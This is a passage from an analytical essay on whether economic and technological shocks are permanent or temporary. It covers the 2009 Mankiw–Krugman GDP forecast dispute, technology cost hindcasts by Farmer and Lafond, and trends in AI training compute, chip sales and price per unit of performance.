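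The Harvard economist Greg Mankiw, John Campbell's co-author in the 1980s, objected that this assumed output was trend-stationary. In *Team Obama on the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Mankiw (2009) accepted that growth is usually fast after a recession ends, but argued that nobody knows in advance when that will be, so a forecaster has to allow for the chance that the recession will continue. He noted that the Council's chart of recoveries left out the recession of 1980. Another recession soon followed, and growth averaged less than 1% in the two years after the 1980 recession ended.

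The Council had also pointed out that deep recessions tend to precede strong recoveries. Mankiw replied that this could happen without a return to trend if the economy is more volatile at some times than at others. Suppose growth is normally distributed and averages 3% a year. If its standard deviation is 2 points, years of negative growth average −0.9% and the other years average 3.3%. If the standard deviation doubles to 4 points, the averages become −2.3% and 4.6%. Recessions are deeper and recoveries stronger, but the best forecast for a future year is still 3%.

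Paul Krugman replied the same day in *Roots of evil (wonkish)* (2009), arguing that the cause of low growth matters. When productivity slows, as it did from 1973 to 1995, there is no reason to expect the loss to be made up. But a severe recession leaves workers and factories idle, and output can grow fast when they return to work. High unemployment tends to fall, and by Okun's law, a rule of thumb linking unemployment to output, falling unemployment means rapid growth. Krugman was in effect identifying the kind of shock by using a second series, unemployment, for which Nelson and Plosser had rejected a unit root.

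In the Atlanta Fed's *Dueling forecasts* (2009), research director David Altig questioned how far unemployment would fall. He pointed out that it had averaged 5% before the 1973–75 recession and then took a couple of decades to return to that level. He expected the financial system and consumer behaviour to change during the recovery, slowing it.

Mankiw offered Krugman a bet that output in 2013 would be less than 15.6% above its 2008 level, but Krugman didn't take it. According to Sumner, output actually grew by slightly under 6.3%. The White House forecast had been too optimistic about 2009, but that explains only a small part of its error. The forecast implied growth of 17% from 2009 to 2013, and actual growth was about 9%.

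Growth was even lower than the random walk forecasts. If normal growth is 2.6%, the fall of about 2.6% in 2009 was a shock of about 5%. By 2013, output was nearly 7% below the level it would have reached with normal growth from 2008. That loss was about 1.3 times the original shock, close to the lower end of the range that Campbell and Mankiw had estimated from postwar data. This calculation attributes the whole shortfall to the recession, but an ageing population or slower productivity growth would have reduced growth in those years anyway.

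Krugman was right that unemployment would fall. It peaked at 10% in late 2009 and was back at 5% by late 2015, but output never grew fast enough to return to its old trend. The weakest part of his argument was its reliance on Okun's law, because unemployment can also fall when people stop looking for work, and each additional worker adds less to output when productivity growth is slow. Krugman later denied having endorsed the administration's forecast. Cushman disputed this in *Paul Krugman Denies Having Concurred With an Administration Forecast*, but it is certainly possible to expect some rebound without expecting 15.6%.

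A series with a unit root can still rebound after a fall. Krugman described the unit root hypothesis as saying that good years never make up for bad ones, which is true of a random walk but not of every series with a unit root.

One forecast can't settle a dispute about a statistical model, but a broader comparison also favours Mankiw. Cushman (2012), in *Mankiw vs. DeLong and Krugman on the CEA's Real GDP Forecasts*, found that standard econometric methods would have supported Mankiw's side of the bet in early 2009. Cushman (2016) compared forecasts over the postwar period. Models with a unit root usually did better than trend-stationary ones, especially in the recoveries from seven recessions. Cochrane's model of output and consumption, which separates permanent shocks from temporary ones, did best overall. This also supports part of Krugman's argument, since identifying the kind of shock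 improved the forecasts.

### The recovery after 2020

After the 2020 recession, unlike the one in 2008–09, American output rose above the path projected before the recession. It fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, much more than in 2008–09, but passed its earlier peak in 2021. By the end of 2024 it was about 12% above its level at the end of 2019. The CBO's projection from January 2020, before the pandemic reached the United States, implied growth of about 9% over those five years.

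A random walk forecast made in mid-2020 would have carried the 9% loss forward indefinitely. A trend-stationary forecast, the kind that failed badly in 2009, would have been much closer to actual output. Unemployment eventually returned to a low level after both recessions, but output returned to its earlier path only after the 2020 recession.

The two recessions had different causes, as they must for Krugman's argument to hold. In 2020, people stayed at home and governments closed businesses, and most of the lost activity could resume once businesses reopened. The recession of 2008–09 followed a collapse in housing and banking, which left households with heavy debts and banks reluctant to lend. Large government payments to households also helped the recovery after 2020, so the difference between the recoveries may reflect policy as well as the original shocks.

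Cochrane's statistical method for sorting shocks treats a fall in output as largely permanent if consumption falls with it. The method could easily have failed in spring 2020, when consumption fell sharply because restaurants were closed and travel had stopped. A forecaster who applied it mechanically would have predicted a lasting loss, but knowing why people had stopped spending could have led them to predict a recovery.

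Output can receive a mostly lasting shock in one decade and a mostly temporary one in the next, so a model that assumes a single long-run response may describe neither shock well.

### Forecasts that average over persistence

Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson (2016) developed a way to forecast average growth over the next 10 to 75 years without first choosing a model of persistence. They discard the short-run movements in growth, which contain little information about the distant future, and summarise the rest in about a dozen weighted averages whose weights follow slow waves. In a 65-year record, 12 such averages capture movements that take longer than about 11 years to complete.

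Müller and Watson then consider many kinds of long-run behaviour. Growth might vary around a constant average, its average might wander permanently, or it might depart from the average and return very slowly. Each possibility implies a different distribution for future growth. They weight each possibility by their prior assumptions and by how well it fits the dozen averages, then combine the distributions. With so few averages, the data rarely rule out any of the main possibilities. The combined distribution could still give intervals that are too narrow if the true persistence is high, so they widen the intervals until these contain the outcome with at least the stated probability at every level of persistence they allow.

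A made-up example shows the effect on a forecast. Suppose growth in output per head has averaged 2% a year for 75 years, with independent annual shocks that have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The 90% interval for average growth over the next 50 years is then 1.4% to 2.6%. If the underlying growth rate also takes a random step each year, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, the interval widens to about 0.9% to 3.1%, although the annual data would look almost the same. Giving the two models equal weight produces an interval of 1.1% to 2.9%. Output per head rises by a factor of 1.7 over 50 years at the bottom of that range and by a factor of 4.2 at the top.

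Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) extended this approach to 113 countries, using data on output per head from 1900 to 2017. In their model, each country's output consists of a component shared by all countries and the country's gap from it. The gaps may close at very different speeds, some so slowly that a century of data can't show whether they are closing at all. The model estimates these speeds using data from all the countries together, and averages over the values that remain plausible.

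Pooling countries gave narrower intervals than forecasting each one from its own history, but Müller, Stock and Watson still describe the uncertainty about the next 100 years as very wide. Small differences in growth compound over that period. If an interval for average annual growth is two percentage points wide, output after a century is more than seven times as high at the top of the interval as at the bottom.

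Lunsford and West compared methods of constructing forecast intervals, including one by Müller and Watson that doesn't require deciding whether a series has a unit root. For series that were probably stationary, its intervals were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. At 50 years, it was no more reliable than the other methods.

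## Evidence from technology costs

Economists have only one history of American output to study, but cost records exist for many technologies. Researchers have made thousands of hindcasts from these records and compared the errors with those each model implies.

### Forecasts from fixed trends

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each, and compared several formulas for how costs fall. In the generalised Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time, while in Wright's law it falls with cumulative production, the total number of units made. For every possible starting year for a forecast, they fitted each formula by least squares to all the earlier data and forecast the later costs. Each forecast started from the fitted line rather than the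 latest cost, which is how one would forecast a trend-stationary series whose deviations from the trend fade at once.

Nagy and colleagues measured forecast error as the logarithm of the ratio between actual and forecast cost, and found that the square root of its absolute value rose roughly linearly with the forecast horizon. It started at 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the formula, and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. With base-10 logarithms and the midpoints of both ranges, the typical error is about 10% one year ahead, 55% ten years ahead and a factor of three twenty years ahead.

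The logarithmic error grows 4.7-fold from a one-year forecast to a ten-year forecast. In the earlier example of a line fitted to seven observations, the error doubled over that span for a trend-stationary series and quadrupled for a random walk. With longer records, it would grow more slowly under both models. Nagy and colleagues' forecast errors therefore grew much faster than they would have if costs had varied independently around fixed lines.

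They considered starting each forecast from the latest cost, but used fitted lines because earlier researchers had stated the formulas that way and because the errors were more stable. Their forecast for solar electricity, which used data from 1977 to 2009, shows the effect of this choice. Solar costs had risen for several years as materials became more expensive, so the last observations lay well above the line, and the forecast for the following year was far below the latest cost. Industry experts correctly expected the rise to be short-lived. Panel prices fell steeply after 2009, so in this case the fixed line was a better starting point than the latest cost.

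### Forecasts from the latest cost

Farmer and Lafond modelled costs as a random walk with drift. They began with 66 series and kept the 53 in which costs had fallen significantly. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive.

For each technology and year, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and projected it forward from that year's cost. This produced 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead. Five changes is very few for a real forecast, but using so few let them make many more hindcasts from short series.

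The errors can't simply be averaged together. The cost of DNA sequencing typically departed from its average yearly change by 0.83 in log terms, while the figure for milk was 0.02. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each forecast error by K, the standard deviation of the changes used to make that forecast. For a random walk with drift, the average square of the result is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m),

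where m is the number of changes and h is the forecast horizon. The second bracket, as before, combines future shocks with error in the estimated drift. The first factor is there because K is also an estimate. It equals 2 with five changes and 1.07 with 33.

The formula does not include the technology's drift or volatility. If the model is right, ten-year forecasts for milk and memory chips should have the same average squared error after the errors are divided by each technology's K. Dividing again by the square root of h + h²/m puts all the horizons on the same scale, and the errors should then follow a single Student t distribution, which resembles the normal but has fatter tails. A 15-year series yields only 45 hindcasts, too few to test the model on their own, but they can be combined with those from other technologies.

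Many of these 6,391 hindcasts overlap, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by simulating the whole dataset many times under a given model and repeating every forecast on each simulated dataset. The spread of the simulated results showed how far the real errors could differ from the formula by chance.

### Which models the errors rule out

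The next table gives the expected squared error of forecasts made this way when the true series follows different models. Errors are measured in units of the variance of one yearly change, which is assumed to be known. As before, φ is the share of a deviation from the trend line that remains a year later.

| Years ahead | Fixed line, independent deviations | Fixed line, φ = 0.5 | Fixed line, φ = 0.9 | Random walk | θ = 0.63 |
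|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 14 | 28 | 30 | 51 |
| 20 | 21 | 41 | 89 | 100 | 171 |

The actual forecast errors grew with the horizon much as they do in the random walk column, but the squared errors were about twice as large. At 20 years, they were therefore about ten times what independent deviations around fixed lines would have produced. This is strong evidence that shocks to technology costs do not disappear within a year or two.

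The hindcasts are much weaker evidence against a slow return to trend. With φ = 0.9, a deviation from trend halves in under seven years, yet the expected forecast errors are nearly the same as for a random walk, even 20 years ahead. This is because the drift is estimated from only five changes, and the error in that estimate hides most of the difference between the two models.

Farmer and Lafond had to allow neighbouring changes to be related, using the θ model, to match the observed errors. Their best match was θ = 0.63, which is further from trend-stationarity (θ = −1) than a random walk (θ = 0) is. At this value, an unexpected 10% fall in cost tends to be followed by a further fall of about 6%, and the combined fall of about 16% is permanent. A trend-stationary series could produce similar errors only if its shocks also grew for some years before they faded.

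### How large is θ?

When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ separately for each technology, they got values much lower than 0.63 on average. They discarded eight estimates that were almost exactly 1 or −1, a sign that the method had failed. Of the other 45, 35 were positive, and the average, weighted by each technology's number of forecasts, was 0.25. In simulations, however, 0.63 clearly fitted the data better. With θ set to 0.25 for every technology, the simulated errors were as far from the predicted distribution as the real errors in only 0.1% to 1% of runs, depending on the measure of distance. With θ set to 0.63, this happened in about 20% of runs.

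The disagreement over θ matters less for forecasts than the gap between 0.25 and 0.63 might imply. At long horizons, a positive θ multiplies the squared error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.47 for θ = 0.25 and 1.90 for θ = 0.63, so the prediction intervals differ in width by only about 14%. Because the multiplier can't exceed 2, a small increase in the errors to be matched requires a large increase in θ. Anything else that enlarges the errors, such as differences in θ between technologies, will also raise the matched θ. I would therefore be wary of reading 0.63 as a measurement of how much shocks grow.

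Even the lower figure may not reflect real momentum. Many of the recorded costs are yearly averages, and Farmer and Lafond note that averaging a random walk creates a correlation between neighbouring changes. If the cost moves continuously, the correlation is about 0.25, which corresponds to a θ of 0.27, almost exactly the average they found. Recording errors have the opposite effect and push θ below zero, and nobody knows how far the two effects cancel. Nagy and colleagues think that their data, which largely overlap with Farmer and Lafond's, almost certainly contain substantial errors.

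θ matters mainly for the width of the interval. When Farmer and Lafond also used it to adjust the central forecasts, accuracy improved by only a few per cent, even one year ahead.

They also checked whether the drift varies over time. Forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the record from 4 changes to 16, by roughly as much as a constant drift implies. If the drift varied, old data would eventually mislead, and forecasts based on long records would lose their advantage. The result was similar with up to 35 changes, though only five technologies had records that long.

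### Weaknesses of the pooled data

Many of the series have only 15 or 20 observations, and Farmer and Lafond did not test them individually for a unit root. They argue for the random walk because it forecasts better than several alternatives, especially at short horizons, and because its forecast errors grow at the expected rate.

The long-horizon evidence comes from few technologies. A 20-year hindcast requires at least 26 observations, and only nine of the 53 series have that many. The milk series, with 79 observations, supplies about a fifth of all hindcasts and nearly half of those at 20 years. Farmer and Lafond found broadly the same results when they gave each technology equal weight and when they dropped a random half of them.

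About three-quarters of the technologies are chemicals or metals, and the data for many of them come from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Producers of different plastics in the 1960s probably faced many of the same changes in energy prices and demand. The simulations treated shocks to different technologies as independent, so they may overstate the strength of the evidence against the lower values of θ.

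Another problem is that Farmer and Lafond used the whole record to select only technologies that improved. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which costs would still be falling in 1990. Excluding technologies that stalled should make progress look more dependable than it was. Even so, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast at long horizons. This tendency was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and the evidence beyond that comes from fewer and fewer series.

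Hindcasts do have one advantage over the theoretical intervals, because several of the series contain clear structural breaks and the hindcast errors include their effects. An interval matched to these errors therefore allows for breaks as large and as frequent as those in the historical data.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, the standard deviation of yearly changes was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A typical shock is 0.096, or about one year of ordinary progress, for a cost that falls by 0.10 a year in log terms, and 0.40, or about ten months of progress, for a cost that falls by 0.50 a year.

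### Costs and cumulative production

A forecaster who knows why costs fall might be able to explain some of these shocks. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law on 51 of the 53 technologies. Researchers usually fit it as a fixed relationship,

y(t) = y(0) + ωx(t) + noise,

where y is the logarithm of cost, x is the logarithm of cumulative production and ω is negative. Lafond and colleagues used changes instead:

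y(t) − y(t−1) = ω[x(t) − x(t−1)] + noise.

Researchers can model cost as a fixed function of production, or model changes in cost as a function of changes in production. This is the same choice as between the trend-stationary and difference-stationary models, with production in place of time. Lafond and colleagues modeled changes, partly for convenience and partly because the fixed relationship often showed signs of a spurious fit. In about half the technologies, its Durbin-Watson statistic was lower than its R², a common warning sign of such a fit.

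Their hindcasts used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than a random walk with drift in time. Production tends to grow exponentially, and cumulative production grows even more smoothly because one unusual year has little effect on the total. If production grows by 10% a year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, growth in cumulative production has a standard deviation of only about 2 points. The logarithm of cumulative production is therefore almost a straight line in time, so the two methods give almost the same forecast.

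For solar panels, the log of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year and ω was −0.380, which implies that log costs fall by 0.121 a year. This matches the average yearly fall in the data. If production growth rose to 0.40 a year, Wright's law would imply a fall of 0.152 a year, whereas someone extrapolating from time alone would see an unexplained break in the trend. The Wright's law forecast assumes that production drives down costs. Lower prices also increase sales, and Lafond and colleagues stress that the assumption is not established.

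Forecasting costs with Wright's law requires a forecast of production, which is harder to extrapolate than cost. Farmer and Lafond warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path. They noted that simply extending solar energy's growth would take it to 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024, solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of all energy.

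*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this research at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. The group has since developed forecasts of production based on S-curves, in which growth is fast at first and then slows. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a median forecast for solar generation in 2050 of about 85 trillion kilowatt-hours, with a 90% interval of 18 to 290 trillion. The top of the interval is 16 times the bottom, even though the method allows for growth to slow.

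### A solar forecast from 2013

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. The 33 yearly changes in the logarithm of the price had an average of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The median forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about 15 cents per watt at 2013 prices.

The variance of the forecast error in the θ model, when the drift is the simple average of past changes, is

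K²[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(h + h²/m)]/(1 + θ²).

With θ = 0.63, the standard deviation is 1.03. The probability that the price will be higher in 2030 than in 2013 is 5%, because the outcome would have to be 1.7 above the median forecast in log terms, or 1.65 standard deviations. The next table repeats the calculation for other models. The first row is for a model with independent deviations around a fixed line, the same variance of yearly changes, and the 2013 price exactly on the line.

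| Model | Standard deviation for 2030 | 95% interval, cents per watt | Chance of a higher price than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | 0.12 | 12 to 19 | practically none |
| Random walk, θ = 0 | 0.76 | 3 to 67 | 1.3% |
| θ = 0.25 | 0.91 | 3 to 90 | 3.1% |
| θ = 0.63 | 1.03 | 2 to 113 | 5.0% |

The interval depends far more on the choice between a fixed line and a random walk than on the choice of θ. A random walk fits solar's own history well. Farmer and Lafond estimated θ for solar alone at 0.05, with a standard error of roughly 0.17, so 0.63 reflects data from other technologies. In a later solar forecast based only on time, Lafond and colleagues used 0.23.

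Panel prices since 2013 have fallen faster than the median forecast. In 2019 the average panel cost about 38 cents a watt, or 34 cents at 2013 prices, against a median forecast of 45 cents. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for roughly 10 cents, or 7 to 8 cents at 2013 prices, against a median of 27 cents. That price is within the 95% interval for θ = 0.63, which extends down to 6 cents, but below the interval for θ = 0, which extends only to 9 cents. The 2024 comparison overstates the forecast error, because the original series is an average selling price and Chinese factory prices were already below average in 2013. Even so, the fixed line's interval would have been much too narrow.

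Quartz reported that solar panel prices rose slightly in early 2021, when polysilicon, the main raw material of most panels, became much more expensive. By 2023 prices were falling steeply again. As with the rise before 2009, a shortage of one material caused a shock that later faded. Most of the other progress in solar has lasted, so a single θ can't represent both kinds of shock.

### Models and experts

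Other energy technologies besides solar also became cheaper than forecast. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019 with forecasts made up to ten years earlier. Some forecasts came from experts whom researchers had asked for a range of possible costs. The others came from four statistical methods that predict costs from time or cumulative production.

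The statistical ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The climate research centre CMCC reports in its summary of the study, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. In forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. A statistical forecaster has to estimate how much past costs have varied, whereas an expert can easily give too little weight to surprises.

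Both approaches were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies, with median forecasts higher than the actual cost. The long-horizon errors in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts were in the opposite direction, with progress slower than forecast. If the technologies were independent and each forecast was equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of the six would be too high 11% of the time. The technologies were related, which makes such a result more likely, so it is only weak evidence of a lasting bias. The problem may have continued, however, as *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites recent studies in which many projections for solar panels and batteries were still too pessimistic.

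Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market changes sped up progress across the whole energy sector. Such a shock moves many costs in the same direction, so the errors in forecasting them don't cancel. A forecaster can therefore estimate the uncertainty for each technology correctly and still be badly wrong about their combined cost.

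## AI compute and price series

Forecasts of AI progress often draw on four series: the compute (number of arithmetic operations) that developers use to train leading models, the world's capacity of AI chips, chip performance per dollar, and the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance. Analysts usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of each series. These fits are weak evidence on whether shocks last, so it helps to look at how companies' actions produce the series.

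### The published growth rates

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

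The next table gives 90% intervals for these or closely related trends. The price estimate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which takes it from earlier work by Gundlach and colleagues. The estimate covers open-weight models (those anyone can download) at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and excludes the effect of cheaper hardware.

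| Series | Change per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 4 to 6 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 times | 2.7 to 4.1 |
| Chip performance per dollar, 2023 to 2025 | 1.49 times | 1.36 to 1.66 |
| Price at fixed performance, algorithmic part | falls 3.22 times | 1.54 to 6.75 |

In its 2024 study of training compute, Epoch AI fitted a line to the logarithm of compute for models that were among the ten largest training runs at their release. It bootstrapped a confidence interval for the slope by refitting the line to 1,000 random resamples of the models and measuring the spread of the slopes. For performance per dollar, it fitted a line to 12 quarterly values and also bootstrapped the interval. For chip sales, it used the standard errors of an ordinary regression.

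Ordinary regression assumes the simplest trend-stationary model, in which deviations from the line are independent, and so does a bootstrap that resamples models or quarters one at a time. The intervals describe uncertainty about the past growth rate and are not prediction intervals for future levels. Epoch uses the lines as summaries and doesn't argue that shocks fade. When it checked its training trend against later models, it started from the compute of an actual model, GPT-3, as a random-walk forecast would. Growth of four to five times a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵.

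That check used growth rates estimated partly from the years being forecast. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for the largest ones. Extrapolating at those rates gives a range of about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ for the largest model of March 2023. GPT-4 falls within that range, but the top is nearly nine times the bottom after less than three years.

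### A check on one of the intervals

The performance-per-dollar series can be recalculated from Epoch's figures for spending by chip type. The standard unit is Nvidia's H100 chip. The average dollar spent on chips at the start of 2023 bought 0.92 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s at their 2025 price, and by the end of 2025 it bought 2.33 times as much. A line fitted to the logarithms of the 12 quarterly averages has a slope of 49% a year, the same as Epoch's.

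The deviations from that line are far from independent. The first two quarters lie above it, the next six below and the last four above again. The Durbin-Watson statistic is 0.4, below the roughly 1.25 expected for a random walk of this length. A random walk with drift fitted to the same 12 values gives growth of 40% a year, with a 90% interval of about 14% to 73%, compared with 36% to 66% for the line.

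Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because neighbouring quarterly changes have a correlation of about 0.6. Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year, as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Twelve quarters cover little more than one such switch, so they can't show how regularly these switches happen.

### When a shortfall in capacity lasts

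Capacity is the sum of past additions, so if companies install fewer chips than they planned this year, those chips stay missing until someone installs extra ones. This is a common argument for lasting shocks, but it applies only to the number of chips. In logarithms, a fixed number of missing chips matters less as the total grows.

Suppose capacity is 10 units and both capacity and yearly additions grow 2.5-fold a year. Companies plan to add 15 units in year one but add only 10. Capacity after that depends on whether later additions return to the original plan, grow 2.5-fold a year from the lower base of 10, or include the missing 5 units in year two on top of that year's plan.

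| Year | Planned capacity | Shortfall if additions return to plan | Shortfall if additions grow from the lower base | Shortfall if companies make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 62.5 | 8% | 28% | 0% |
| 3 | 156 | 3% | 31% | 0% |
| 4 | 391 | 1% | 32% | 0% |

When additions return to plan, capacity stays 5 units short for good, but the proportional shortfall shrinks by a factor of 2.5 each year. In the notation for a trend-stationary series, φ is about 0.4 and the half-life is about nine months. Nobody has to build anything extra. More generally, if capacity grows by a factor G each year and a share δ of chips retires, the share of a small proportional shortfall that survives is

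φ = (1 − δ)/G.

For a stock that grows by 3% a year with no retirements, such as a mature railway network, φ is 0.97 and a missed year of building affects the stock for decades. By contrast, at 2.5-fold annual growth, the last two years of additions make up 84% of all the AI chip capacity ever sold. Epoch AI gives the same reason for not extending its sales data further back.

A lasting shock to capacity therefore requires a lasting shock to additions. In the middle case, the shortfall grows from 20% towards a third, so in logarithms the long-run shortfall is about 1.8 times the initial one. This case is plausible when the shock damages whatever limits additions. Output can return to plan after a one-quarter shortage of memory chips, but it could stay lower for years if a manufacturer cancels a factory. Lower capacity might also reduce revenue from AI services, and so reduce orders the following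 year.

Returning to plan is hard, though, because additions in the example have to rise from 10 to 37.5 in one year, which is 3.75-fold growth instead of 2.5-fold. Advanced packaging and memory limited chip output in 2025, according to a March 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Suppliers of either can't expand that fast at will.

The effect of a shock can depend on whose capacity one measures. In October 2023, for example, new US export controls banned sales to China of the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Epoch AI estimates that sales of the two chips fell from about 66,000 H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2023 to 23,000 in the fourth, and lists none after that. Nvidia's total sales of computing power still rose by 31% in the fourth quarter, as other customers bought far more H100s, and the world series has no visible drop.

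China's supply did not recover in the same way. Nvidia began selling China a much weaker chip, the H20, in early 2024. By the end of that year, H20 sales were about 49,000 H100 equivalents a quarter, still fewer than before the ban. Chips designed for China then made up about 4% of the computing power Nvidia sold, down from 19%. These figures exclude smuggled chips and Chinese-made ones. The shock lasted because the policy stayed in place, and a change of policy can reverse it. Epoch AI records that H20 sales ended around April 2025 but that Nvidia would be allowed to sell the stronger H200 in China in 2026.

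A delay in opening a data centre is closer to a purely temporary shock. Epoch AI tracks the record for computing capacity at a single site, which rose from 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 in June 2025. If the next record-setting site opens six months late, the record stays flat for six months and then jumps to its planned value. Epoch's chip sales series wouldn't show the delay, because Epoch counts chips when companies sell them rather than when the chips start running.

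A single data centre also matters less than its size suggests. The largest known one has a capacity of 1.5 million H100 equivalents, while Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips at 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. But if every project slipped by six months and growth then resumed at 2.5-fold a year, running capacity would stay 37% below its old path.

For world capacity, it is better to model chip sales and add them up than to treat the stock itself as a random walk. Shocks to sales appear to last at least partly. The slowdown after 2023 has persisted for almost three years, and a line extended from the start of 2024 at the 2023 growth rate would have been about nine times too high by mid-2026. A random walk in sales would have started each forecast from the right level but overestimated growth until its drift estimate fell to match the slower rate. Quarterly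 data begin only in 2022, and for some manufacturers only in 2024, so no test could distinguish a permanent change in growth from a slow return to an older trend.

The starting date also affects the published growth rate. The table's estimate of 3.3-fold growth includes the 2023 surge, but the 2.5-fold estimate doesn't. Epoch AI described the 3.3-fold figure as growth in total capacity, although it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. Total capacity and quarterly sales grow at the same rate only when growth has been steady for a while.

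### Plans that aim at a path

The best argument that shocks fade is that companies plan towards a target and work harder when they fall behind it. Moore's law is the standard example. From the late 1990s until 2016, chipmakers and their suppliers jointly published the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which set out what each generation of equipment and materials had to achieve and by when. A firm that fell behind had a strong reason to catch up, because its suppliers and customers were working to the same dates.

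Intel tried to return to its long-run pace and failed. After its 14-nanometre chips arrived late, in 2014, it planned an unusually large increase in transistor density, about 2.7-fold, for the 10-nanometre generation. The ambitious design proved very hard to manufacture, and Intel reached volume production only in 2019. If density had doubled every two years, it would have risen 5.7-fold in those five years. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reached a similar density about a year before Intel, so the industry's best chips also fell behind, but by less than Intel's.

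AI companies have budgets and roadmaps as well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier Epoch projection. This fits the target argument, but the series has stayed close to its projection and so has had few large shocks, which means it can't show how companies would respond to one.

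They are also becoming less able to catch up. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to fund extra building through borrowing, new investors or cash reserves. A data centre with a gigawatt of power capacity also takes about two years to build, so a company that discovers a shortfall today can't fully correct it before late 2028. It is therefore safer to assume that most of a construction shortfall will persist in the short term.

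Roadmaps matter more for performance per dollar. If one chip generation ships six months late, the delay has no lasting effect if the next ships on its original date, but it does if all later generations are delayed too. There have been too few generations of AI chips to tell which is typical.

Epoch AI assigns most chips one price for their whole sales run, which makes temporary shocks harder to see because a brief shortage or discount does not change the recorded price. The series does change when people buy a different mix of chips. The H20 offered about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100 and accounted for 11% of spending in the first quarter of 2025. Excluding it raises that quarter's average performance per dollar by 9%. When export rules removed the H20 from the market, the measured average rose without any chip becoming better or cheaper.

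For forecasting performance per dollar over the next few years, a model of changes is the more cautious choice, mainly because the data have stayed above or below the fitted line for long periods. This evidence is weaker than Farmer and Lafond's for other technologies, because they could check forecasts against later costs. The AI chip series is too short for that at horizons beyond a year or two.

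### Efficiency methods and temporary prices

The price of running a model depends on hardware, algorithms and what sellers choose to charge. Estimates of how fast it falls vary widely. Epoch AI compared prices for several performance levels on six benchmarks and found that they fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, so Epoch was unsure they would continue. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year and attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. But the cost of running frontier models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year.

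Prices fall more slowly when models are grouped by product tier than when ability is held fixed, because the models in a tier improve each year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, a fall of at most 1.9-fold a year. For flagship models, an exponential trend explained only 3% of the variation, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

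The argument for lasting shocks is strongest for AI compute and price series, because people don't forget a published method. FlashAttention, which runs a core step of language models with far fewer memory transfers, came out in 2022 with free code, and standard software included it within a year.

But a method can stay in use permanently and still cause only a temporary shock to the logarithm of costs. Suppose a new method cuts costs by 30%, and another group would have found it a year later. Costs are 30% below their expected path for that year and then return to it, although everyone still uses the method. Such near-duplicates do occur. Two Google researchers published a related memory-saving technique about six months before FlashAttention. The effect lasts if the early discovery also brings forward the discoveries that build on it.

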